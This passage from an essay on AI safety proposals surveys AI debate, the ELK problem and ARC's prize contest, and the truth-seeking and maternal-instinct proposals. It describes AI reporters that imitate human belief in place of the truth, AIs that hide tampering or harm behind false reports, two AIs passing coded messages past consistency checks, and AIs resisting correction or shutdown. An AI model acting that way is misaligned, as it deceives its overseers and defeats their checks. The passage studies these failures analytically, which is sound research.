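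Carro and colleagues tested human judges on unfamiliar topics such as mirror life, and arranged for about half of them to start with a false belief. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after a debate, while consultancy made no significant difference. With two answers to choose from, 57.6 per cent is not far above guessing, and well short of the 90 per cent that the OpenAI team wanted. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0, though that drop could be due to chance. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a partial explanation. In its tests on code, logic and mathematics, debate beat consultancy only if the judge was above a certain level of ability.

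A newer objection would apply even if the honest side always won. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that a debater can usually win with many different sets of accurate statements and can choose the set that serves its own purposes. For example, an AI that correctly argues that a bridge is unsafe could pick the evidence that makes one particular contractor look bad. In their model, each statement reveals only a little about the hidden matter, but the total revealed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They propose checking for a consistent slant across several rounds, which narrows the debater's freedom to choose but doesn't remove it.

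### Whether the objection travels with the proposal

Anyone who reads about debate today has a good chance of coming across the obfuscated arguments problem. Dozens of later posts and comments link to the December 2020 post. They include a summary of safety work at Google DeepMind and the research agenda of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team. BlueDot Narrated's *Debate Update* is an audio version of the post for people taking BlueDot's AI safety courses. Li and colleagues explain the problem in their introduction, as do Guan and Hou, and Carro and colleagues mention it in a clause.

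Kenton and colleagues leave the flaw out of both their introduction and their review of related work, although their co-author Brown-Cohen has spent years on the problem. They may have thought it irrelevant because their debates consist of a solution and a short criticism. But they present debate as an approach that could keep working as models grow more capable, and a reader who starts with their paper would not learn why long arguments are especially difficult for debate to handle.

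The problem also affects iterated amplification, a related proposal by Christiano in which an AI answers a hard question by breaking it into easier ones. A reader who asked about this in the comments on the December post received a short version of the argument and was told that a full post would follow soon. Some years later, another reader looked for that post and could not find it.

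## A contest that tested 197 proposals against known counterexamples

By 2021 Christiano had spent some time looking for ways debate and amplification could fail, and he thought the worst difficulty would remain even if both worked perfectly. An AI might work out something important, such as that a camera is showing a fake picture, but have no reason to report it. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) described this problem, which researchers now call ELK, and their own failed attempts to solve it.

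A few weeks later Christiano's organisation, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), offered prizes for better ideas. Each entry had to withstand a published list of counterexamples, so the contest provides the best available count of how often people propose ideas that others have already considered.

### A diamond and a camera

The example in the ELK report is a vault that protects a diamond with machinery too complicated for people to operate, so an AI operates it. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show. The AI searches through many sequences and carries out the one whose predicted video people would rate highest.

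A video that ends with the diamond seemingly on its pedestal gets the same high rating whether the diamond is still there or somebody has stolen it and taped a photograph of it over the lens. To predict what the camera will show after such a theft, the predictor has to account for the photograph. Its calculations therefore contain information about the theft that people watching the video don't have.

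Christiano and colleagues wanted to ask it. They would add a second output to the AI, the reporter, which answers questions by drawing on the predictor's calculations. People would train the reporter on easy cases where they know the right answer, such as clumsy thefts, and hope that it stays honest in hard ones. Unfortunately, two very different reporters would pass this training. A *direct translator* puts what the predictor knows into plain language. A *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after watching the video, and says that. Asked whether the diamond is still in the vault, they would answer like this:

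| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | No | No |
| The AI swaps it for a fake that nobody could detect | No | Yes |

People can't label the undetectable swap correctly, and the two reporters agree on everything else, so training doesn't favor the translator. If people mislabel even one case, training favors the simulator, because it repeats their mistake. Extra cameras would help only until the AI found a plan that fooled all of them.

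### The builder and the breaker

Christiano and colleagues looked for solutions by playing a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a way to train the reporter, and the breaker describes a possible world in which that method produces a dishonest reporter. The builder must then show that the breaker's story is implausible or contradicts itself, or propose a new method. To win a round, the breaker must argue that the AI understands the question and knowingly gives a plainly wrong answer. A false answer about whether the diamond is in the room counts, but a debatable answer to a philosophical question doesn't.

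Suppose the builder asks one person to operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label what really happened. If the camera has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of, the operator might exploit one that the observers don't check. A reporter that imitates the observers would then give wrong answers in training. But a reporter that checks all 100 weaknesses would answer perfectly in training and still miss an attack based on physics that no human knows.

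The builder might then use AI assistants to teach people the missing physics. Christiano and colleagues assumed for the sake of argument that methods such as debate would make these assistants honest. Their breaker replies that training a network to predict something may cost much less than finding out why it happens. A future version of AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, might cost far less to train than a system that could also explain those shapes. The assistants would then lag behind the predictor unless developers spent far more on them than ARC considered practical.

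Since better data did not seem to be enough, Christiano and colleagues looked for ways to make training more likely to produce the translator. One idea was to favour simple reporters, because the predictor has already located the diamond and the translator only has to report what it found. The breaker's counterexample is a predictor that tracks individual atoms. Recognising a diamond among them could take a longer program than imitating a guard who looks at a screen.

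Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) explains another idea by comparing the reporter to a Chinese interpreter whom you suspect of making things up. You could secretly play the interpreter a recording in Klingon and see whether the translation is still fluent. Similarly, trainers could attach the reporter to a different predictor and penalise the reporter if its answers still sounded good. But a human simulator could learn to recognise its usual predictor and give nonsensical answers whenever it was attached to another.

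### What an entry had to survive

The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, published in January 2022, turned the game into a contest. To win $5,000, an entrant had to propose a training method that the breaker could not defeat with any known counterexample. ARC reserved $50,000 for a proposal that it had not already considered and that either seemed promising enough or took a new idea to break.

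The announcement listed nine features of a difficult world. An entry had to work in a world with all nine, or argue that some of them were impossible or inconsistent with each other. In plain words, they include these:

- Translating the predictor's knowledge can take any amount of computing, while imitating a person is easy.
- The AI can work out what people will believe before it works out what is true.
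- After the AI has tampered with the vault, no later check shows anything wrong, perhaps because it has connected the cameras and controls to a convincing simulation.
- Undetectable tampering has nothing recognisable in common with the kinds that people can detect.

Each feature rules out some easy answers. For example, if undetectable tampering resembles nothing people have caught, training the AI on the attempts they did catch won't help.

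Entrants could email a rough outline to find out whether it might qualify. ARC gave four people a total of $11,000 for ideas they had proposed before the contest, and added the relevant counterexamples to the list. When several entrants sent in similar ideas, ARC could post a public comment with the idea and a counterexample that every later entry had to address.

These rules prevent most of the losses seen in the earlier cases, where objections to tool AI and debate circulated for years in phone calls, emails and private documents. The contest's known counterexamples were written down in the one place where every entrant had to look, and nobody could win by ignoring them.

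### Sixteen versions of one idea

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people in the first round, which closed in mid-January. *ELK First Round Contest Winners* announced $70,000 in prizes for eight people but lists only seven. Karnofsky, who had proposed tool AI a decade earlier, would have received another $15,000 but was ineligible because he sat on ARC's board.

By the deadline a month later, the total had reached 197 proposals. Nobody won the $50,000 prize, but the Alignment Research Center awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000, according to its *ELK prize results*.

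ARC wrote that several submissions contained tricks or counterexamples it had not seen before, but that most explored approaches it had already considered. It said it had "underestimated how much convergence there would be". A few families of proposals, grouped by the counterexamples that defeat them, covered about 90 per cent of the submissions. For one family, which rewards the reporter for being useful to a second AI, ARC credited fifteen individuals and a team of three, including Karnofsky and several professional safety researchers.

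ARC never gave a figure for "most". The 90 per cent is the share of submissions that fitted one of the families, not the share that ARC had already thought of.

### Three families and how they fail

Suppose the camera shows the same picture whether the diamond is safe or a thief has hacked the camera. The human simulator outputs "the diamond is safe" in both cases because it bases its answer on the picture, while the direct translator gives different answers. Some entrants therefore proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, or depend more on the predictor's internal state.

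A dishonest reporter can earn this reward by answering at random. Suppose a person who saw the picture would put the chance of a theft at 10 per cent. The reporter can use some digits from the predictor's internal state to pick a random number from one to ten, and report a theft whenever it gets a one. Its answers vary and depend on the internal state, but they have nothing to do with the diamond. ARC had already listed this trick, so the best entries of this kind received only honourable mentions.

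A better plan is to reward the reporter for useful answers, since random ones help nobody. A second AI receives the answers and tries to use them for some task, usually guessing the predictor's internal state. The more the answers help, the larger the reporter's reward. A true account of what is happening in the vault should help a lot.

But the two AIs could communicate in code. If the reporter can say either "Yes" or "Yes, it is", ten such answers can carry any of 1,024 messages, whatever the questions were. ARC thought channels like this are almost always available, and gave only honourable mentions to entries that such channels would defeat. Stronger entries limited the reporter to a few fixed answers and required those answers to be consistent with one another.

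To beat the stronger entries, the breaker needs facts that a reporter can make up without contradicting anything, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. The builder can ban questions about the moon. But in a vault where tampering is possible, the video leaves many relevant facts open, including whether anybody has tampered. The reporter might use its answers to that question, the one people most need answered, to send coded messages. ARC considered the existence of such facts a substantial extra assumption about the world, so it gave these entries prizes. It is also much less clear that training would produce such a code than that it would produce random answers, because the coded answers have to pass every consistency check without using too much computation.

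Sam Marks, who won $20,000 in the first round, was the only winner credited with requiring the reporter to be continuous. For example, a robber might steal the diamond behind a screen showing a film of it. The screen takes one second to raise on the first attempt and half as long on each attempt after that. On the tenth attempt it goes up between two frames, so the camera misses it. The direct translator gives nearly the same answer for the ninth and tenth attempts, because the diamond is gone in both. The human simulator reports a theft on each of the first nine attempts, then reports that the diamond is safe on the tenth. Trainers could therefore penalise a reporter whose answers change sharply when the predictor's internal state has barely changed.

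This fails if the predictor stores its knowledge in something like sentences. Inserting the word "not" barely changes the internal state but reverses the meaning, so an honest translator's answers must change abruptly, and the simulator may be smoother. Requiring the predictor to store its knowledge more smoothly does not obviously help, because a small change in a ball's momentum can abruptly change its position a few seconds later. ARC had found no definition of continuity that reliably favours the translator.

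### How far to trust the count

Every entrant had access to the nine features and a long report on methods that had already failed. The contest therefore shows how often people return to known ideas after someone has explained their flaws. People who suggest ideas over lunch or in an interview have usually seen no such list, so they probably repeat old ideas more often.

The ELK report may also have caused some of the convergence, since the entrants had all just read it. It had discussed penalising a reporter that depends on the wrong parts of the predictor, and six people won credit for variations of that idea, so their proposals were not independent discoveries.

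Dividing the 32 prizes by the 197 proposals gives 16 per cent, but this is not the share that got past the list, because entrants could submit several proposals and normally received no more than one prize. ARC warned that failing to win was not a consistent sign of a proposal's value. It had made "many fuzzy judgment calls", and its standards had differed slightly between the two halves of the contest. It apologised for any mistakes but had no time to correct them.

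The same small organisation set the problem, wrote the counterexamples and judged the entries. Outsiders can't easily check how it sorted the entries into families, because it published summaries of the families and left entrants to decide whether to post their own submissions.

*Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, a forum post encouraging people to enter, says the contest existed mostly to find potential recruits for ARC, which then consisted of Christiano and Mark Xu. This gave newcomers a good reason to enter even if their ideas were old, and ARC said it did not want to reward only new ideas. The count may therefore exaggerate how often experienced researchers repeat known ideas, though the family with sixteen entries shows that they do it too.

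### Whether the worst case is the right test

The breaker can win this game with any possible world, however unlikely. ARC said that the situations it described "may or may not come up in practice". A method that loses the game might therefore still work on every AI that anyone builds.

The breaker sometimes had to resort to an extreme counterexample, as it did against one family of prizewinning entries. These entries proposed compressing the predictor's internal state so that it could still be used to answer questions about the vault but no longer revealed what the camera showed, which would deprive a human simulator of the information it needs. ARC replied that the compressor might do the human simulation itself and store only the result. The simplest way to do this requires listing every possible world, and ARC wrote that it was unclear whether the counterexample was computationally feasible.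 ARC expected a real compressor to translate honestly in some places and imitate people in others.

Christiano and colleagues worked this way for two reasons. They feared that a method that works on human-level AI could stop working soon afterwards, leaving too little time to find another. They also thought researchers could move faster with imaginary cases, finding a flaw on paper in an afternoon instead of after months of experiments.

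*Surprised by ELK report's counterexample to Debate, IDA*, a LessWrong post, questions the cost requirement that rules out the AI assistants. It is hard to see why the requirement should matter to a vault owner, who could pay for more computing. The post's best guess is that Christiano and colleagues were thinking of the real world, where developers compete, and did not adjust their story to match. That seems right, but it means the counterexample shows only that AI assistants might be too expensive, not that they would fail.

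*Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* points out that the game can also be played with probabilities. A builder who claims only that a method will probably work can dismiss an improbable counterexample. ARC's version is better for discovering flaws than for choosing between proposals, because it does not distinguish a method that would fail tomorrow from one that would fail only in a very strange world.

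The list also left out objections to the project as a whole, so contestants could win a prize without answering them. Astral Codex Ten quotes Nate Soares, lead author on *Corrigibility*, who thought ELK avoided the hard part of alignment. He thought an AI might suddenly become far more capable and start using concepts the reporter could not follow, just when people most needed to understand it.

### ELK in 2025 and 2026

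The problem is still unsolved. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) turns the central argument of 2021 into theorems. In one example, an AI learns to judge computer code from an engineer's verdicts. If the engineer's mistakes follow a learnable pattern, an AI that performs as well as possible in training will copy the engineer instead of reporting what it believes. If the engineer makes no mistakes in training but would make some on harder code, training may produce either an honest AI or one that copies the engineer.

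The title overstates the theorems, which show that feedback on an AI's behaviour cannot guarantee honesty, but not that dishonesty is likely. The theorems apply to training methods that do not favour one equally capable AI over another, whereas the contest's prizewinning families of proposals were designed to do so. The result is consistent with what ARC had told entrants, which was that better data alone would probably not solve ELK and that they would have to look inside the network.

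Friedl and colleagues also assume that people and the AI divide the world into the same concepts, while ARC built all its counterexamples on a mismatch between human and AI concepts. The problem therefore does not depend on that mismatch. Friedl and colleagues say their results also apply to Scientist AI.

Experimenters have also looked for hidden knowledge in real language models. *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026) describes 2023 work in which Alex Mallen and colleagues trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name Bob appeared. Simple classifiers applied to the models' middle layers could often still recover the right answer. In 2025 other researchers trained models to keep a secret, such as a particular word, and compared ways of extracting it. So methods that fail in ARC's imaginary worlds can work on some real models. Unlike anyone guarding the diamond in ARC's scenario,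 though, the experimenters knew the hidden answers and could tell when a method had succeeded.

Several entrants proposed an idea that has since come back, which was to train an AI on the judgements of increasingly careful evaluators and hope that it would generalise to a better evaluator than any in the data. Some versions labelled each judgement with the evaluator's quality. ARC objected that the AI would probably learn how people had produced the labelled judgements, and might behave badly when given a label that this process could never produce.

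*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) proposes something very similar. In one experiment, a model checked users' answers to one-digit sums and earned rewards for accepting them even when they were wrong. Labels indicated how easily each evaluator could be swayed. When tested with a label that had never appeared in training, for an evaluator who could not be swayed at all, the model accepted wrong answers 21.6 per cent of the time, compared with 47.9 per cent for a model trained without labels. The model learned to follow the labels in six of the nine training runs.

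That is an improvement, but people can easily check one-digit sums, and ARC was worried about tampering that even a very careful evaluator would miss. Harris and colleagues cite the ELK report and explain the direct translator and the human simulator, but their discussion of ELK does not mention ARC's objection, which had been public for more than four years.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has changed direction. In April 2022, Xu still put the chance of a worst-case solution at about one in three. That November, ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* set out a new approach to distinguishing a diamond that stays in the vault from one that only appears to. By 2025, ARC was aiming to explain neural networks in a formal language, as described in *Competing with sampling*. The explanation might be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, but an algorithm could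 use it to predict what the network will do.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had published its counterexamples carefully, but it was slower to write down the objections to its own new plan. David Matolcsi worked there from October 2023 to January 2025 and noticed that many of the key questions had not been written down. He volunteered to fix this, but kept putting it off because he could not describe the plan in a way that sounded right to Christiano and Xu. He left very sceptical and then published his criticisms, with ARC's support, in a series that includes *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025). ARC's own *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* recommends the series.

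One of his objections was that any explanation has to take some facts as given, such as that "Obama" often follows "Barack". "The model behaves nicely when asked to" might then also be taken as given, and a model that is only pretending would go undetected. ARC replied in 2026 that the plan had changed. An explanation must now account for everything in the network's own computation, and only facts about the data, preferably simple ones, may be taken as given. ARC described the new answers as bolder and easier to falsify, but admitted that separating facts about the data from facts about the computation still needed real work.

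In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) announced that he was back as executive director and that Jacob Hilton, one of the contest's winners, was vice president of research. He gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time, and thinks there is a 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing alignment methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. If the plan is going to fail, he thinks there is a good chance of finding out within six to twelve months.

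The Alignment Research Center has launched another contest, in which entrants try to improve its algorithms for estimating how random neural networks behave. A computer can measure accuracy on that task, so the judges should have to make fewer subjective judgments.

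## Proposals made in interviews and talks: truth-seeking AI and maternal instincts

Two widely reported proposals began as spoken remarks, and neither had to address a list of counterexamples first, as entries in the ELK contest did. In April 2023, Elon Musk told the Fox News host Tucker Carlson that an AI devoted to understanding the universe would probably spare humanity because people are interesting. In August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, told a conference in Las Vegas that AI needs something like maternal instincts towards humans.

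### Too interesting to destroy

*Elon Musk says he will start ‘TruthGPT’ AI* (Inquirer Technology, 2023), a Reuters report based on excerpts released before the broadcast, describes Musk's plan for a rival to ChatGPT. Musk called the planned system "a maximum truth-seeking AI" and thought this approach might be the best path to safety. He said an AI that cares about understanding the universe is "unlikely to annihilate humans because ...".

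By July Musk had a company, xAI, and had said more about his idea in a live audio discussion on Twitter and a later follow-up. Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023) quotes both at length. Musk preferred making an AI curious to programming it with morality, because if you program in morality, "you have to ask whose morality". He also worried about the Waluigi effect, in which an AI that has learned exactly what good behaviour is may need only a small push to do the opposite. He called his idea the best thing he could come up with, and said he would pause work on superintelligence if he could.

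The argument is stronger than a one-sentence summary suggests. Many safety proposals try to stop an AI from doing something it would otherwise do, such as disabling its off switch, whereas a curious AI would have its own reason to leave people alone. Unlike a dead planet, billions of people keep doing things that nobody predicted, and the AI could not keep observing a civilisation it had destroyed. The designers would also not have to agree on a moral code.

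Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, answered on 17 July 2023 that scientists are curious about fruit flies too, but this rarely benefits the flies. An AI could be interested in people without wanting them to be well. It could find human suffering as interesting as human happiness, or let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group.

The AI's interest in humans can also run out. Suppose that watching human society yields 100 units of new knowledge in the first year and half as much in each year after that, while taking the Earth apart to build an enormous particle accelerator would yield 40 a year. By the third year society yields only 25, and the AI starts building. (The numbers are invented, but Alexander's own forecast ends with the accelerator.) A defender could answer that people keep changing, so the yield never falls that far. But the AI might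 get the same surprises with fewer resources from simulated people, or from another creature it finds more interesting than us.

Alexander's other objection is that nobody knows how to make a maximally curious AI. Developers can reward behaviour that looks curious, but many different goals would produce that behaviour. He imagines an AI that explores the jungles of Guatemala and the moons of Neptune and passes every test of curiosity. Its learned goal may be certainty about the position of every atom in the solar system, which would be easiest to achieve if the solar system were empty. Or it may care only about things that already exist, and forbid people to have children because children would complicate matters. If it has learned to seek complexity, it might prefer random noise to people.

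He accepted that every AI company faces this difficulty, but thought curiosity made it worse. Developers who train an AI to follow orders can see it fail at office work today and correct it before it becomes dangerous, but it is unclear what work a maximally curious AI would do. An obedient AI that Musk had ordered to be curious would also stop when he told it to. This second advantage assumes that the obedience training worked, and the research on off switches gives some reason to doubt that.

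Alexander found little evidence for the Waluigi effect. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT hard against Nazism, and he had never seen it flip and start praising Hitler. He added that if the effect were real, a curious AI could also flip and prefer dull moon rocks to interesting cities. The second reply is stronger because it doesn't depend on how the chatbots of 2023 behaved.

He liked the motive behind the plan, though, since an AI that permanently holds one group's present values might prevent moral progress. As an alternative for some later date, he suggested telling an AI to follow morality as human literature understands it, and then as we would understand it if we were wiser. He didn't object to an AI that wants to understand the universe, as long as this wasn't the whole safety strategy. He also acknowledged that Musk might have a larger plan that he had misunderstood.

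Bengio's Scientist AI is the closest to a precise version of truth-seeking AI, although it came from a different line of thought. Its Predictor is meant to give true answers without being curious or seeking out the truth. Bengio considers this safer because he fears that an oracle with a stake in its predictions would prefer an empty world, much like the AI in Alexander's solar system example.

xAI describes its mission as advancing "our collective understanding of the universe", which repeats the goal without answering the objections to it. But all of Musk's remarks quoted above date from 2023. He has spoken about AI many times since, and any of those interviews or posts could contain a reply.

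### A mother and her baby

Hinton had expressed a simpler form of his idea earlier, in the University of Toronto's *The Godfather in Conversation*, an interview from the time of Google's PaLM model. He hoped people could keep AI systems "caring much more about people than they care about themselves".

In a talk in Las Vegas on 12 August 2025, Hinton attacked the usual alternative to maternal instincts, which is to keep people dominant over submissive machines. Egan reported the talk for CNN in *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive*. Hinton said AI systems would be much smarter than us and would find ways round any such arrangement. He also expected any smart agent to adopt two subgoals, staying alive and gaining more control. He knew of only one case in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one, "a mother being controlled by her baby". *‘They’re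 going to be much smarter than us’*, in the Las Vegas Review-Journal, gives his slogan as "We need AI mothers rather than AI assistants".

This proposal is attractive because people would not have to outwit the AI. A baby can't overpower its mother or check her reasoning, but its crying gets her out of bed because she already wants it to be well. If an AI wanted the same for us, we would gain from its growing power. It would also have a reason to keep wanting it, since a mother offered a drug that would end her love for her child would refuse it for the child's sake. Hinton made this point when he said that most AI mothers "won't want to get rid of the maternal instinct". The coffee robot resists being switched off for the same kind of reason, but here the AI's resistance to change would benefit us.

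"Most" allows for exceptions. If 99 AI systems out of 100 keep the instinct, our safety depends on whether they can restrain the other one. Hinton also admitted to the audience that it wasn't clear to him how to build the instinct technically, and he urged researchers to work on it. He therefore offered a research goal rather than a method.

### What the critics said

Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist and old friend of Hinton's, spoke at the same conference the next day. Egan reported her as saying, "I think that's the wrong way to frame it." She called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency, and said no one should be asked to give up their dignity.

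Li was objecting to what would happen if the plan succeeded. A baby with a good mother is safe, but its mother decides when it sleeps and where it lives. This lack of control is a drawback if Hinton promised only survival, but a failure mode if he promised that people would stay in control, as his remark about the baby suggests. Li's reply is also incomplete, because she asks everyone to build and use AI responsibly without explaining what would stop a much smarter system from taking over.

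Emmett Shear, who briefly ran OpenAI and now heads the alignment company Softmax, also spoke at the conference. He favoured building collaborative relationships between people and AI over instilling human values in AI.

*Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026) develops a worry similar to Li's. It builds on the writer Brian Christian's suggestion that a powerful AI could spoil us, as an overindulgent parent spoils a child, until we can no longer do much for ourselves. The paper also points out that care is morally neutral, since a drug cartel cares about its business as much as Médecins Sans Frontières cares about its work. So a designer who wants a caring AI still has to decide what it should care about. The paper nevertheless argues that care should guide the design of AI.

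According to TechCentral.ie, the philosopher Paul Thagard objected that maternal care in humans depends on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers lack. He argued that a machine could at best simulate caring, and might stop doing so when its incentives changed. The objection about incentives is serious, but the one about chemistry is less so because people would be just as safe with an AI that reliably protected them and felt nothing. According to the article, the idea of a maternal instinct is also doubtful because experiences of pregnancy, birth and caregiving vary so much.

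Alexander's 2023 objection about training applies here almost unchanged. Developers could reward an AI for behaviour that looks caring, but an AI that wants people to be calm, or to depend on it, might behave the same way during training. If the maternal instinct came out slightly wrong, the stability that Hinton counts on would become a problem, because an AI with a mistaken idea of our welfare would resist correction in the belief that it was protecting us.

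### Care in a world with four people

*From Model Training to Model Raising* (2025) proposes building values into a language model from the start by bringing it up somewhat like a child. The training texts would be put in a chosen order and written as first-person experience, so that the model could not function without its values. The paper says that it offers food for thought and no concrete solution.

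*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) is much more precise. Balogh argues that a machine has to be a child before it can be a mother, and builds a tiny world in which a "mother" network raises a "child" network. In the main version, up to four people get thirsty. The child can bring them water, swap poisoned water for clean, or earn points from a task of its own. It has two steps to serve each request.

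The mother stops harmful actions, does the right thing herself, and trains the child to grade actions as she does. Then she leaves. A grade of 1 means no harm, 0.2 means that somebody goes without water, and 0 means poisoning. If somebody is waiting, the water is poisoned and two steps remain, the grades are as follows:

| The child's action | Grade for this step alone | Grade after looking ahead |
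|---|---|---|
| Give the poisoned water | 0 | 0 |
| Do its own task | 1 | 0.2 |
| Do a faster, better-paid version of the task | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Swap the water for clean | 1 | 1 |

The child needs both steps, one to swap the water and one to serve it, so using one to work on its own task is not as harmless as it first looks. The child may take only actions with a grade of at least 0.5, so it has to swap the water. If no action reaches 0.5, it takes one with the highest grade. When an action affects several people, the lowest grade counts, which is one answer to whose mother the AI is supposed to be.

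Hinton wants AI to care about us more than about itself, and Balogh shows that this can mean either penalizing harm or forbidding it. If the child loses 50 points for harming someone, it will still do so for a task worth 60. A fixed penalty works only if nothing the child wants can ever be worth more. Balogh therefore forbids the harmful actions outright and lets the child choose freely among the rest. In one set of tests, Balogh raised the reward for the child's own task from 2 to 60, and the grades the child had learned did not drift.

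Balogh's most useful experiment compares a child that learned from reports with one that graded what actually happened to the person. Balogh added an action called "hide", which gives a high reward, leaves the thirsty person waiting and produces a report that all is fine. The child that learned from reports hid on almost every step and caused 22 times the unavoidable harm, while the reported harm was zero. The other child caused no more than the unavoidable harm. This is the same problem as the diamond and the camera, and anyone who wants an AI to "care about people" would have to say whether it should care about what happens to them or about what is reported.

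In the final tests, on this world and a second one in which the child has to avoid saying something hurtful, the trained networks caused no avoidable harm in 486 episodes. The method had failed an earlier test, for which Balogh fixed the criteria in advance. Two of the criteria were badly chosen, and one run in five still caused a good deal of avoidable harm because its grades were based only on what happened one step ahead. The method also fails if two people can ask for water at once, unless somebody redoes the list of situations and the grades.

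These results show that the idea is coherent, which a talk could not show. But people have to supply the definition of harm and a correct model of the world. Balogh did not test a child more capable than its mother, and has no general result on whether the child would choose to keep the mechanism that forbids harm. The guarantees hold only while something protects that mechanism. Hinton hoped that a caring AI would protect it without being asked, but this remains untested.

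### What Hinton said afterwards

In Toronto on 12 November 2025, someone asked Hinton whether work on the proposal had begun. "Not really," he answered, in a recording that Balogh quotes, and he called the proposal one of the great hopes. GZERO Media (2025) reports that he repeated the idea on television that December.

By May 2026 Hinton had a little more to say about method. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*, reports a talk in New York where he compared choosing training data to choosing a child's books, and asked whether anyone would teach a child to read from the diaries of serial killers. He thought companies interested in humanity's future would make many different bets on how to develop better beings. He said "nobody's putting much effort into" making AI that cares about us.

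The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied within days that language models are not beings but interactive fiction, trained to predict what real beings say. The coffee robot jams its switch without having any inner life, so Marcus's claim doesn't imply that the problem is less urgent, though Lichtenberg thinks it would remove much of the urgency if true. Marcus's point does count against assuming that a model that talks like a caring mother will act like one.

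Hinton's position changed most clearly on 20 October 2026, at a festival in Tenerife. He again urged developers to build lasting concern for people into AI. But EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People*, relaying the Spanish news agency EFE, says he questioned whether the protective drive could endure in systems able to change their own code. Fourteen months earlier, he had expected most AI mothers to keep that drive. Armstrong had raised much the same doubt about his own proposal in 2010. It is unclear whether any critic prompted Hinton to raise the doubt.

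He still held to the idea three days later, when he gave a lecture in Vienna. TU Wien Informatics' *Vienna Gödel Lecture 2026 with Geoffrey Hinton* (2026) had promised "a way of reframing the problem" of living with superintelligent AI, and Balogh confirms that this meant the mother and child. Hinton is not relying on maternal instincts alone, since Constantin (2026) reports in *‘We’re creating alien beings’* that he joined 400 scientists that same month in calling for a global body to contain AI.

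Over these fifteen months Hinton mostly repeated the proposal, adding a hint about training data and one new doubt. However, most reports of his talks are short, so he may have answered Li or Thagard in remarks that no journalist reported.

### What the press passed on

Reporters brought both ideas to a larger audience than forum posts reach, and some changed the ideas in retelling them. The Associated Press story in Fortune (2023) quotes Musk's phrase about understanding the universe, then gives his reasoning as "an AI that wants to understand humanity is less likely to destroy it". That is a different proposal, and part of Alexander's criticism would not apply to it, because an AI devoted to understanding humanity would not leave that work to build particle accelerators.

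The headline of BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI* is about convincing AI that it is our mother, but according to the article, Hinton wants to train AI to develop maternal instincts. An AI could reject the false belief that it is our mother as soon as it looked at the evidence, whereas a motive can't be disproved that way. The headline of Rogelberg (2025), *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, calls getting more control the technology's "goal", but Hinton had called it a subgoal, something an AI would want only as a means to other ends.

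Copying takes a proposal further from its source. In October 2026, more than a year after the talk in Las Vegas, Sina's *图灵奖和诺奖双料得主辛顿绝望改口* (2026) told Chinese readers that a despairing Hinton had changed his mind and wanted people to give up control. Sina took the text from one social media account, which had taken it from another, and the text drew on a blogger's clip of an interview.

Objections were most likely to be repeated when a famous person raised them alongside the proposal. CNN included Li's disagreement in the same article as the proposal, and TechCentral.ie later repeated it with Thagard's. But Lichtenberg's article of June 2026 sums up the maternal proposal in one sentence and mentions neither Li's objection nor Hinton's admission that he didn't know how to do it. The article does include a critic, Marcus, but he was responding to a different claim.

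Reporters find a missing definition harder to cover than a disagreement. Man of Many, a men's magazine, admitted it was unsure what "maximum truth-seeking" means and then moved on to the next quotation. To show what might go wrong, Alexander had to invent several definitions of curiosity and a way of training it, and Musk could fairly have said that he meant none of them.

Spoken proposals also have no standard venue for replies, so how many people hear a criticism depends on who makes it. Li spoke at the same conference and a CNN reporter asked for her view, while Alexander responded on his own blog.

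## Why known objections go unheard: the cases compared with research on groups

The five cases differ in where objections got lost on the way from discovery to an answer. (For debate, the dates are those of the obfuscated arguments problem.)

| Case | Channel | First written objection | First answer by supporters | What prompted the answer | Where objections were lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool AI and Scientist AI | Phone call, emails, blog posts | Tallinn, May 2011 | Karnofsky, within weeks | Tallinn's direct questions | Writing down: the institute's full reply stayed in conversation until 2012 |
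| Off switch | Technical papers | Armstrong on his own method, 2010 | 2015, admitting there was no solution | The authors' own analysis | None of the main ones |
| Debate | Preprint, then blog posts | Private document before 2020; in public by February 2020 | December 2020, admitting there was no fix | The team's own experiments | Writing down where outsiders could read it |
| ELK | Report and prize contest | The 2021 report, before any entries | Entrants, January 2022 | The contest rules | Reaching supporters, but only after the contest |
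| Truth-seeking AI and maternal instincts | Interviews and talks | Alexander, July 2023; Li, August 2025 | None known | – | Reaching supporters or being answered |

Critics usually found the flaw quickly, within a day or so for Bengio's post and Hinton's talk. Most answers came from people who had a particular reason to reply, such as a direct question or a prize. Nobody could require Musk or Hinton to reply.

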